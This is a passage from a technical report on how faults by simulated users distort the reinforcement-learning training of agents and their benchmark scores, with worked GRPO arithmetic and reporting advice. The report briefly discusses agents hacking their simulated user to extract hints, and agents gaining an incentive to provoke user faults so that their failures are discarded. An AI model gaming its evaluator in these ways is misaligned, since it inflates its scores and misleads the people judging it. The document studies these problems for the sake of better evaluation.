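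These changes can repair the cause of a fault, while StressSim's penalty removes the incentive for the fault but leaves its cause in place. Cai and colleagues report overall scores about 15% above the best earlier method. That figure alone doesn't show how much of the gain came from correct attribution, because the coding agent can change the rewards and settings as well as the simulated user.

### How user faults distort the agent's training

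Many developers train agents with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same task. Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *LOGIGEN*, use a version of it to train agents on generated business tasks. In the basic method, attempt i with reward R_i has the advantage

A_i = (R_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

The same advantage applies to everything the agent wrote in an attempt. Training makes that text more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Zeng and colleagues sensibly exclude the user's messages from the update because they aren't training the user, but as a result the whole correction for a failed attempt is applied to the agent.

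Suppose an agent makes eight equally good attempts, and the simulated user spoils two of them. The rewards are six 1s and two 0s, with a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The six successes each have an advantage of +0.58 and the two spoiled attempts each have −1.73, so the update makes the agent's correct behaviour in those two less likely. If only one attempt were spoiled, its advantage would be −2.65, so a rarer fault brings a heavier penalty each time it occurs.

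If the agent did much the same thing in all eight attempts, these pushes roughly cancel, since six times 0.58 equals two times 1.73. Random user faults mainly add noise and slow the agent's learning. Faults do serious harm when they are more common after some kinds of behaviour than after others. Suppose that asking an extra question raises the agent's chance of success from 60% to 70% with a faithful user, but gives the simulated user a 20% chance of a critical fault. The agent's success rate after asking is then 0.7 × 0.8, or 56%, so training teaches it not to ask. In this example, any fault rate above about 14% has the same effect.

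When every attempt in a group fails, all the rewards equal the mean, so the agent learns nothing. A simulated user that always withholds a necessary detail therefore wastes computing time but doesn't teach the agent anything false. Wang and colleagues remove groups in which all attempts earned 0 or all earned 1, so that each update contains useful comparisons.

This filter could give intermittent user faults more influence as the agent improves. Once an agent has mastered a task, all eight attempts with a faithful user succeed, and the filter removes the group. If the user spoils 5% of attempts, at least one of the eight fails in 1 − 0.95^8, or 34%, of groups. The filter keeps those groups, although all of their training signal comes from user faults and is wrong.

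Methods that give each turn its own advantage can reduce or worsen this problem. Zeng and colleagues measure how close the database is to the goal state and add a penalty to any turn that moves it further away. Suppose a customer needs two database records changed. The agent changes the first correctly, but the customer then gives the wrong order number for the second. Following the customer's instruction undoes the measured progress of 0.5, so that turn receives an extra penalty of 0.5, even though the agent acted correctly.

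*Not Every User Says It All* proposes STAGPO, a training method that compares turns from similar situations. Before each action, the agent writes down what the task requires, what information is still missing and how it is trying to get it. STAGPO then compares a turn in which the customer's date is missing with turns from other attempts that also lack it, so the agent is blamed less for the missing date. On ToolWOZ, a set of booking tasks, the smaller of two agents succeeded on 76.8% of tasks after STAGPO training and 72.0% after GRPO, with users whose replies were missing sentences in both training and testing.

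STAGPO is less suited to handling false information on those tasks. It groups attempts by which details the agent knows but not by their values, so an attempt with the wrong date is compared with attempts that have the right one.

### What removing the user's failures would change

A developer can also remove spoiled attempts before computing the advantages. In the example with six successes and two spoiled attempts, the remaining rewards are all 1, so the agent correctly learns nothing. If the group instead had four successes, two agent errors and two spoiled attempts, all four failures would have an advantage of −1 with the spoiled attempts included. Removing the spoiled attempts would penalize only the two agent errors, each with an advantage of −1.41.

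The filter must cover successes as well as failures. Suppose an agent never asks whether the customer has anything else to exchange, and it succeeds in two of eight attempts only because the simulated user mentions the second item against its instructions. Each of those two successes gets an advantage of +1.73, although the agent behaved no better than in the six failures. If the filter removed only failures, training would still reinforce the agent's behavior in those two attempts.

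Filtering also gives a struggling agent an incentive to provoke user faults, because discarded failures are not penalised. If a judge blamed the airline traveller in *PIPA* for inventing reservation numbers and discarded the episode, the agent's insistence on a reservation number would go uncorrected. Replaying the conversation from just before the user's fault, with that fault repaired, would keep the agent's earlier behaviour in the comparison.

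The filter should remove only failed attempts that no competent agent could have completed, because agents need practice at recovering from user faults. In an experiment with 150 partial ToolWOZ dialogues, *Not Every User Says It All* reports that restoring a lost reply raised the success rate by 11.0 percentage points, and that asking the user once to repeat it recovered 41% of that gain. That share was 25% in the 105 dialogues where an audit confirmed that a needed detail had been lost. An agent that had learned to ask at the right point could have completed some of these tasks.

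### What experiments have measured

Zeng and colleagues compared training with a predictable user and training with a more varied one. Both users ran on the same language model, the first at a temperature of 0.1 and the second at 1.0. (Temperature controls how random a model's word choices are.) With the predictable user, the agent's training reward rose faster and reached a higher level, but its performance on τ²-bench got worse. Performance did not decline with the varied user.

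They call this user-simulator hacking and suggest that an agent can learn phrases that draw extra hints or favourable replies from the user. The diverging scores show that the agent became too specialised to its training user, but not that it was extracting hints, since an agent that had met too little variety could also do badly. Reading a sample of late training conversations to see whether the user disclosed information too early would distinguish the two explanations.

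*Not Every User Says It All* gives the closest measurement of what withholding does to training. During training, the experimenters gave each sentence of the user's replies a 20% or 40% chance of being replaced by a marker showing that it was inaudible. The user didn't know which sentences the agent had missed. They then tested the trained agents with an unaltered user. The table gives results for the larger of the two agents, which has four billion parameters.

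| User during training | Success on τ²-bench shop tasks | Success on ToolWOZ |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 46.7% | 77.3% |
| Unaltered | 53.9% | 85.5% |
| 20% of sentences lost | 45.1% | 84.0% |
| 40% of sentences lost | 47.1% | 85.9% |

On the shop tasks, training with the unaltered user added about seven points, while training with either damaged user added almost nothing. On ToolWOZ, the damage made little difference. The shop result is suggestive but uncertain, because the test had only 34 tasks and three runs of one ToolWOZ configuration differed by as much as 6.1 points. The smaller agent's shop results were also inconsistent. Compared with training with the unaltered user, it scored lower when the user lost 20% of its sentences but higher when the user lost 40%.

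This problem is also easier than ordinary withholding, such as a simulated user silently omitting a date, because the marker shows the agent that something is missing. Lost sentences resemble only one kind of fault, so these results don't show what happens when the user invents facts or changes its goal.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of attribution, so the benefit of filtering out user-caused failures remains an inference from the arithmetic. A direct test would train the same agent with and without the filter, then evaluate both versions with a faithful user. A third version, trained after discarding the same number of attempts at random, would control for the change in the amount of data. Because results vary between runs, each version would need several training runs before a difference of a few points meant much.

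## Effects on reported agent scores

Evaluators who publish an agent's score must decide how to handle episodes spoiled by faults in the simulated user. They can keep these episodes, drop them, rerun them, or report the range of scores the agent might have received without the faults.

### One set of episodes, several scores

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks and succeeds on 60. An evaluator reviews the 40 failures and finds 12 in which the simulated user's fault would have made any competent agent fail. The evaluator then reviews the 60 successes and finds 15 false successes, in which the user did part of the agent's work, such as by mentioning an item before the agent asked for the full list.

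| Treatment | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every episode | 60/100 | 60.0% |
| Drop the 12 user-caused failures | 60/88 | 68.2% |
| Count those 12 failures as successes | 72/100 | 72.0% |
| Drop the 12 failures and the 15 false successes | 45/73 | 61.6% |

An evaluator who checked only the failures would report a gain of 8 to 12 percentage points, most of it because the successes went unchecked. Removing failures can't lower a score, so checking only failures biases the correction in the agent's favour. Removing both failures and successes can move the score either way. The score stays the same when the share of successes among the removed episodes equals the raw score. Here that share is 15 of 27, or 56%, which is close to the raw score of 60%, so the score barely changes.

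Dropping episodes assumes that the agent would have succeeded as often in them as it did in the rest. Calculating bounds avoids that assumption. With a faithful user, the agent would score 45% if it failed all 27 doubtful episodes and 72% if it succeeded in all of them. The range is wide because more than a quarter of the episodes are in doubt. Dropping episodes also leaves less data. The 95% interval for 45 successes in 73 episodes runs from 50% to 72%, so the difference between 60.0% and 61.6% is too small to be meaningful by itself.

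Keeping every episode prevents a judge's mistakes from affecting the score, and it is reasonable when critical faults are rare. But those faults limit the score an agent can achieve. If the simulated user spoils 12% of episodes at random, a perfect agent scores 88%, and its pass^4 is 0.88^4, or 60%. With a fault rate of 2%, the limits are 98% and 92%. A fault rate that hardly matters for a weak agent can therefore hide differences between strong ones, especially in pass^4.

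### How much the successes matter

Jain and Sandhu found at least one broken instruction in 24.4% of successful episodes. Their published rates are detailed enough to calculate how different exclusions would change the score of their agent, GPT-5.5, across all seven simulated users.

| Domain | All episodes | Without failures that contain a user violation | Without any episode that contains one |
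|---|---|---|---|
| All four, pooled | 74% | 81% | 76% |
| Telecom | 91% | 96% | 93% |

On the pooled episodes, removing only the failures with user faults raises the agent's score by seven points, while removing both successes and failures with user faults raises it by two. Even the 76% score may be too high, because some simulated users break their instructions only after the agent has made an error, and dropping those episodes removes genuine agent failures.

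In telecom, a high agent score is a poor guide to whether the simulated user followed its instructions. The agent succeeded despite a user violation in 39.7% of all telecom episodes. It succeeded in 94.7% of episodes with either Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1-mini as the user, but Sonnet 4.6 followed all its instructions in 47.4% of episodes, compared with 73.7% for GPT-4.1-mini.

The kinds of fault affect the score very differently. If every case that Jain and Sandhu counted was a separate episode, goal deviation occurred in about 5% of episodes and premature disclosure in about 18%. At those rates, goal deviation, which had a pass-rate gap of 0.515, lowered the agent's overall score by at most about 2.6 points, while premature disclosure, which had a gap of only 0.043, lowered it by about 0.8 points.

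Premature disclosure affects how much work the agent does more than it affects the agent's score. In successful episodes, the agent made on average 1.06 fewer tool calls and asked 0.26 fewer questions when the user disclosed too much, and both numbers fell for all seven simulated users. If a benchmark also reports how many steps an agent takes, the user's disclosures will therefore make the agent look more efficient than it is. The agent's average number of turns varied by 26% depending on which model played the user.

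A success can be genuine even when the simulated customer disclosed something early. If the customer volunteers a phone number that the agent asks for in every other conversation, the agent would almost certainly have got it anyway. But if the customer volunteers the second item to exchange, the disclosure may have removed the only difficult part of the task. When it is unclear whether the disclosure mattered, the evaluator can delete it from the message and rerun the conversation from that point several times. If the agent still usually succeeds, the original success should stay in the score.

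### What an adjusted score removes

Kantharuban and Mueller publish an adjusted success rate alongside the raw one:

adjusted success = successes / (successes + failures blamed on the agent)

The adjusted success rate excludes failures blamed on the user or the environment. This raised the agent's success rate from 0.61 to 0.75 with people as customers, and from 0.70 to 0.81 with the benchmark's standard simulated user running on GPT 5.4 Mini. The formula keeps every success, including any that the user helped to produce, so the adjusted rate cannot be lower than the raw one.

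With human customers, most of the increase in the agent's success rate must come from excluding failures blamed on the environment or left without a usable label. The customers caused failures in about 8% of episodes, and removing only those episodes would raise the rate from 0.61 to about 0.66. For the simulated user, removing only the failures it caused would raise the rate from 0.70 to about 0.77. Evaluators should report the effects of excluding user-caused and environment-caused failures separately, because a reader may accept that a broken answer key is unfair to the agent but doubt that a vague customer is.

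The adjusted score also depends on the simulated user. When Kantharuban and Mueller replayed human conversations with different simulated users, the same agent's raw success rate ranged from 0.07 to 0.73 and its adjusted rate from 0.30 to 0.85. Some of the remaining spread is legitimate, because a demanding but fair user should lower an agent's score. But adjusted rates can be based on very few episodes. The user with the raw rate of 0.07 had an adjusted rate of 0.53, which implies that only about 13% of its episodes were counted in the adjusted rate.

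The adjusted rates are based on separately selected samples, so the conversations kept for one simulated user may involve easier tasks than those kept for another. An evaluator can reduce this problem by comparing scores only on tasks where both users produced a usable conversation, and by giving each task equal weight.

### Reruns depend on the agent

Rerunning a faulted episode looks safer than dropping it because the task stays in the score. Sharma and colleagues retry a task up to 15 times to collect the five valid conversations used to score it.

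An agent can influence whether the user's behaviour is valid. One test paired an emotional user, one of the hand-written difficult users, with three agents in the shop. The user model and the judge were the same throughout. The last column of the table shows how far each agent's success rate could move if it also included the rejected conversations, assuming that later attempts were as likely to be valid as first attempts.

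| Agent | First attempts judged valid | Success rate in valid conversations | Possible range over all conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4-nano | 46% | 37.6% | 17% to 71% |
| kimi-k2.6 | 94% | 49.2% | 46% to 52% |
| gemini-3.8-flash | 92% | 60.8% | 56% to 64% |

With 50 first attempts for each agent, the gap between 46% and 94% is much too large to be due to chance. The differences between agents also vary with the test setup. On the airline tasks with the emotional user, gpt-5.4-nano had the highest share of valid first attempts, at 90%, compared with 78% for kimi-k2.6 and 80% for gemini-3.8-flash.

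Under the validity rules, an agent's own mistakes could cause a conversation to be rejected. If the agent ignores a request, a frustrated customer may repeat the complaint until the judge rejects the conversation as repetitive. If the agent needlessly transfers the customer to a human after two messages, the conversation fails the check that the customer supplied all the required information, because the customer had no chance to finish. In both cases the conversation is rerun, and the agent's mistake is not counted in its score.

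A small example shows how large the effect can be. Two agents each handle half their conversations well and half badly, succeeding in 80% of the good half and 10% of the bad half. Both therefore have a true success rate of 45%. The judge rejects 5% of all conversations with one agent. With the other, it rejects 5% of the good conversations and 60% of the bad ones, because this agent's mistakes provoke the user into repeating itself. After reruns, the first agent still scores 45%, while the second scores

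(0.5 × 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.40 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.40) = 59%

The results for gpt-5.4-nano fit this pattern. It succeeded in 37.6% of valid shop conversations with the emotional user but only 26.8% with the ordinary one, even though a difficult customer shouldn't make the task easier. The judge may have discarded the conversations that went worst. The emotional user may also have explained its problem more fully, since it followed different instructions. Comparing the agent's success rates in rejected and accepted conversations would help distinguish these explanations without new episodes.

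Evaluators can reduce the error in the score by rerunning flagged successes as well as flagged failures. In the opening example, rerunning only the 12 user-caused failures would add about seven successes and bring the score to 67%, because the 15 false successes would still count. Resuming each dialogue from just before the user's fault is better than rerunning it from the start, because it keeps the agent's earlier mistakes in the episode.

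### Whether the ranking changes

Simulated users can make an agent's score quite inaccurate. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, GPT-5.2 succeeded on 63.6% of τ-bench tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. Most of the general-purpose models used to simulate users raised the agent's score relative to its score with people, while the four models trained specially to imitate people or users lowered it. Many readers use a benchmark only to choose between agents, and an error that raises every agent's score equally doesn't affect that choice.

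Those results don't establish whether the ranking of agents would change, because the participants talked to only one agent. The researchers repeated part of the study with Gemini-3.1-Pro as the agent, but they did so to check whether their ranking of *simulated users* held up. Kantharuban and Mueller also list the effect on agent rankings as untested.

The agent's 63.6% success rate with people also depends on an exclusion rule. A model judged whether each participant had played the role properly and answered the survey with care, and the researchers kept only the conversations that passed. In a trial on 51 conversations, the model rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher had accepted. If participants who misread their instructions were more likely to fail both the task and this check, the agent's true success rate with people was below 63.6%, and its score with simulated users was too high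 by more than the published gap.

Excluding faulted episodes can change a ranking when agents have different numbers of them. Below, agent A is the agent from the opening example, and agent B has an invented record with fewer user faults.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Successes in 100 episodes | 60 | 63 |
| User-caused failures | 12 | 4 |
| False successes | 15 | 5 |
| Raw score | 60.0% | **63.0%** |
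| Score without user-caused failures | **68.2%** | 65.6% |
| Score without either kind of faulted episode | 61.6% | **63.7%** |
| Range if every faulted episode is in doubt | 45% to 72% | 58% to 67% |

Agent B leads on the raw score, agent A leads after the one-sided correction, and agent B leads again when the false successes are also removed. The ranges overlap almost completely, so these episodes can't establish which agent is better.

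In the same comparison using the real shop results for the emotional user, and leaving chance aside, gemini-3.8-flash stays ahead of kimi-k2.6 whatever the outcomes of the rejected conversations, because their ranges don't overlap. The range for gpt-5.4-nano covers both of theirs, but it would have to do far better in its rejected conversations than in its valid ones to overtake them. That seems unlikely, though the valid conversations alone don't rule it out.

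A simulated user that treats agents differently can distort their ranking more directly. When Zhou and colleagues made a simulated user favour one agent, Kendall's tau with the reference ranking fell by only 0.04. If they tested the same nine agents as in their comparison of simulated users, the favouritism put less than one extra pair of agents in the wrong order on average, because nine agents form 36 pairs and each extra misordered pair lowers tau by 2/36, or about 0.056.

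That average can hide large changes for individual agents, and Zhou and colleagues report substantial shifts in the scores and ranks of selected agents. Favouring an agent that the simulated user had ranked too low moves the ranking closer to the reference, while favouring one it had ranked too high moves it further away, so the two effects partly cancel in an average over agents. A buyer choosing between the favoured agent and its nearest rival would still get the wrong advice, so Zhou and colleagues are right to recommend reporting effects agent by agent.

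Simulated users with no planted bias also rank agents differently. Zhou and colleagues had six of them assess the same nine agents and compared the results with a ranking based on real users' reactions. The user from SimulatorArena reached a tau of 0.67, meaning it put 6 of the 36 pairs of agents in the wrong order. Zhou and colleagues' own simulated user, running on Sonnet 5, reached 0.44, or 10 wrong pairs, although it scored higher for fidelity both across the population and within individual conversations. Nine agents are too few to show that one user is reliably better at ranking, but choosing the most faithful user doesn't guarantee the most accurate ranking. These rankings are based on how satisfied the users seemed, so the results could differ for rankings by task success.

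Adversarial users can reverse the ranking of two agents without any fault that the judge detects. In the StressSim results, gemini-3.8-flash beat gpt-5.6-sol with the ordinary shop user and when each agent faced users tuned against itself, but it trailed by 14 points when both faced the users tuned against gemini-3.8-flash. A comparison under adversarial users should therefore test each agent with users tuned against it, use the same search budget for each, and state which agent the users were tuned against.

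### What a report should state

A reader needs enough information to undo the evaluator's exclusions or apply different ones. For each agent, a report should give:

- **The fault counts.** How many successes and how many failures contained a critical or helpful user fault, with the main kinds listed separately. Failures caused by the environment need their own count.
- **The exclusion rule.** What counted as a fault, who or what judged it, whether the judge knew the outcome, and whether the rule covered successes. If the evaluator reran episodes, the report should also give the share of valid first attempts, the limit on retries and the number of tasks that reached it.
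- **The scores before and after.** The raw score, the score after exclusions and the number of episodes behind each, along with the range that the excluded episodes leave open.

A report that compares agents should also include whether their ranking stays the same under each treatment. The fault counts help explain any change. If one agent has three times as many excluded episodes as another, the evaluator should read a sample of them to check whether that agent's behavior triggers the faults.

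For claims about real customers, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* recommends testing broadly with simulated users, then having people complete a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and includes both easy and hard ones. The report should state whether the agents ranked in the same order in the smaller test. Checking this requires people to talk to at least two of the agents, ideally the ones whose order is in doubt.
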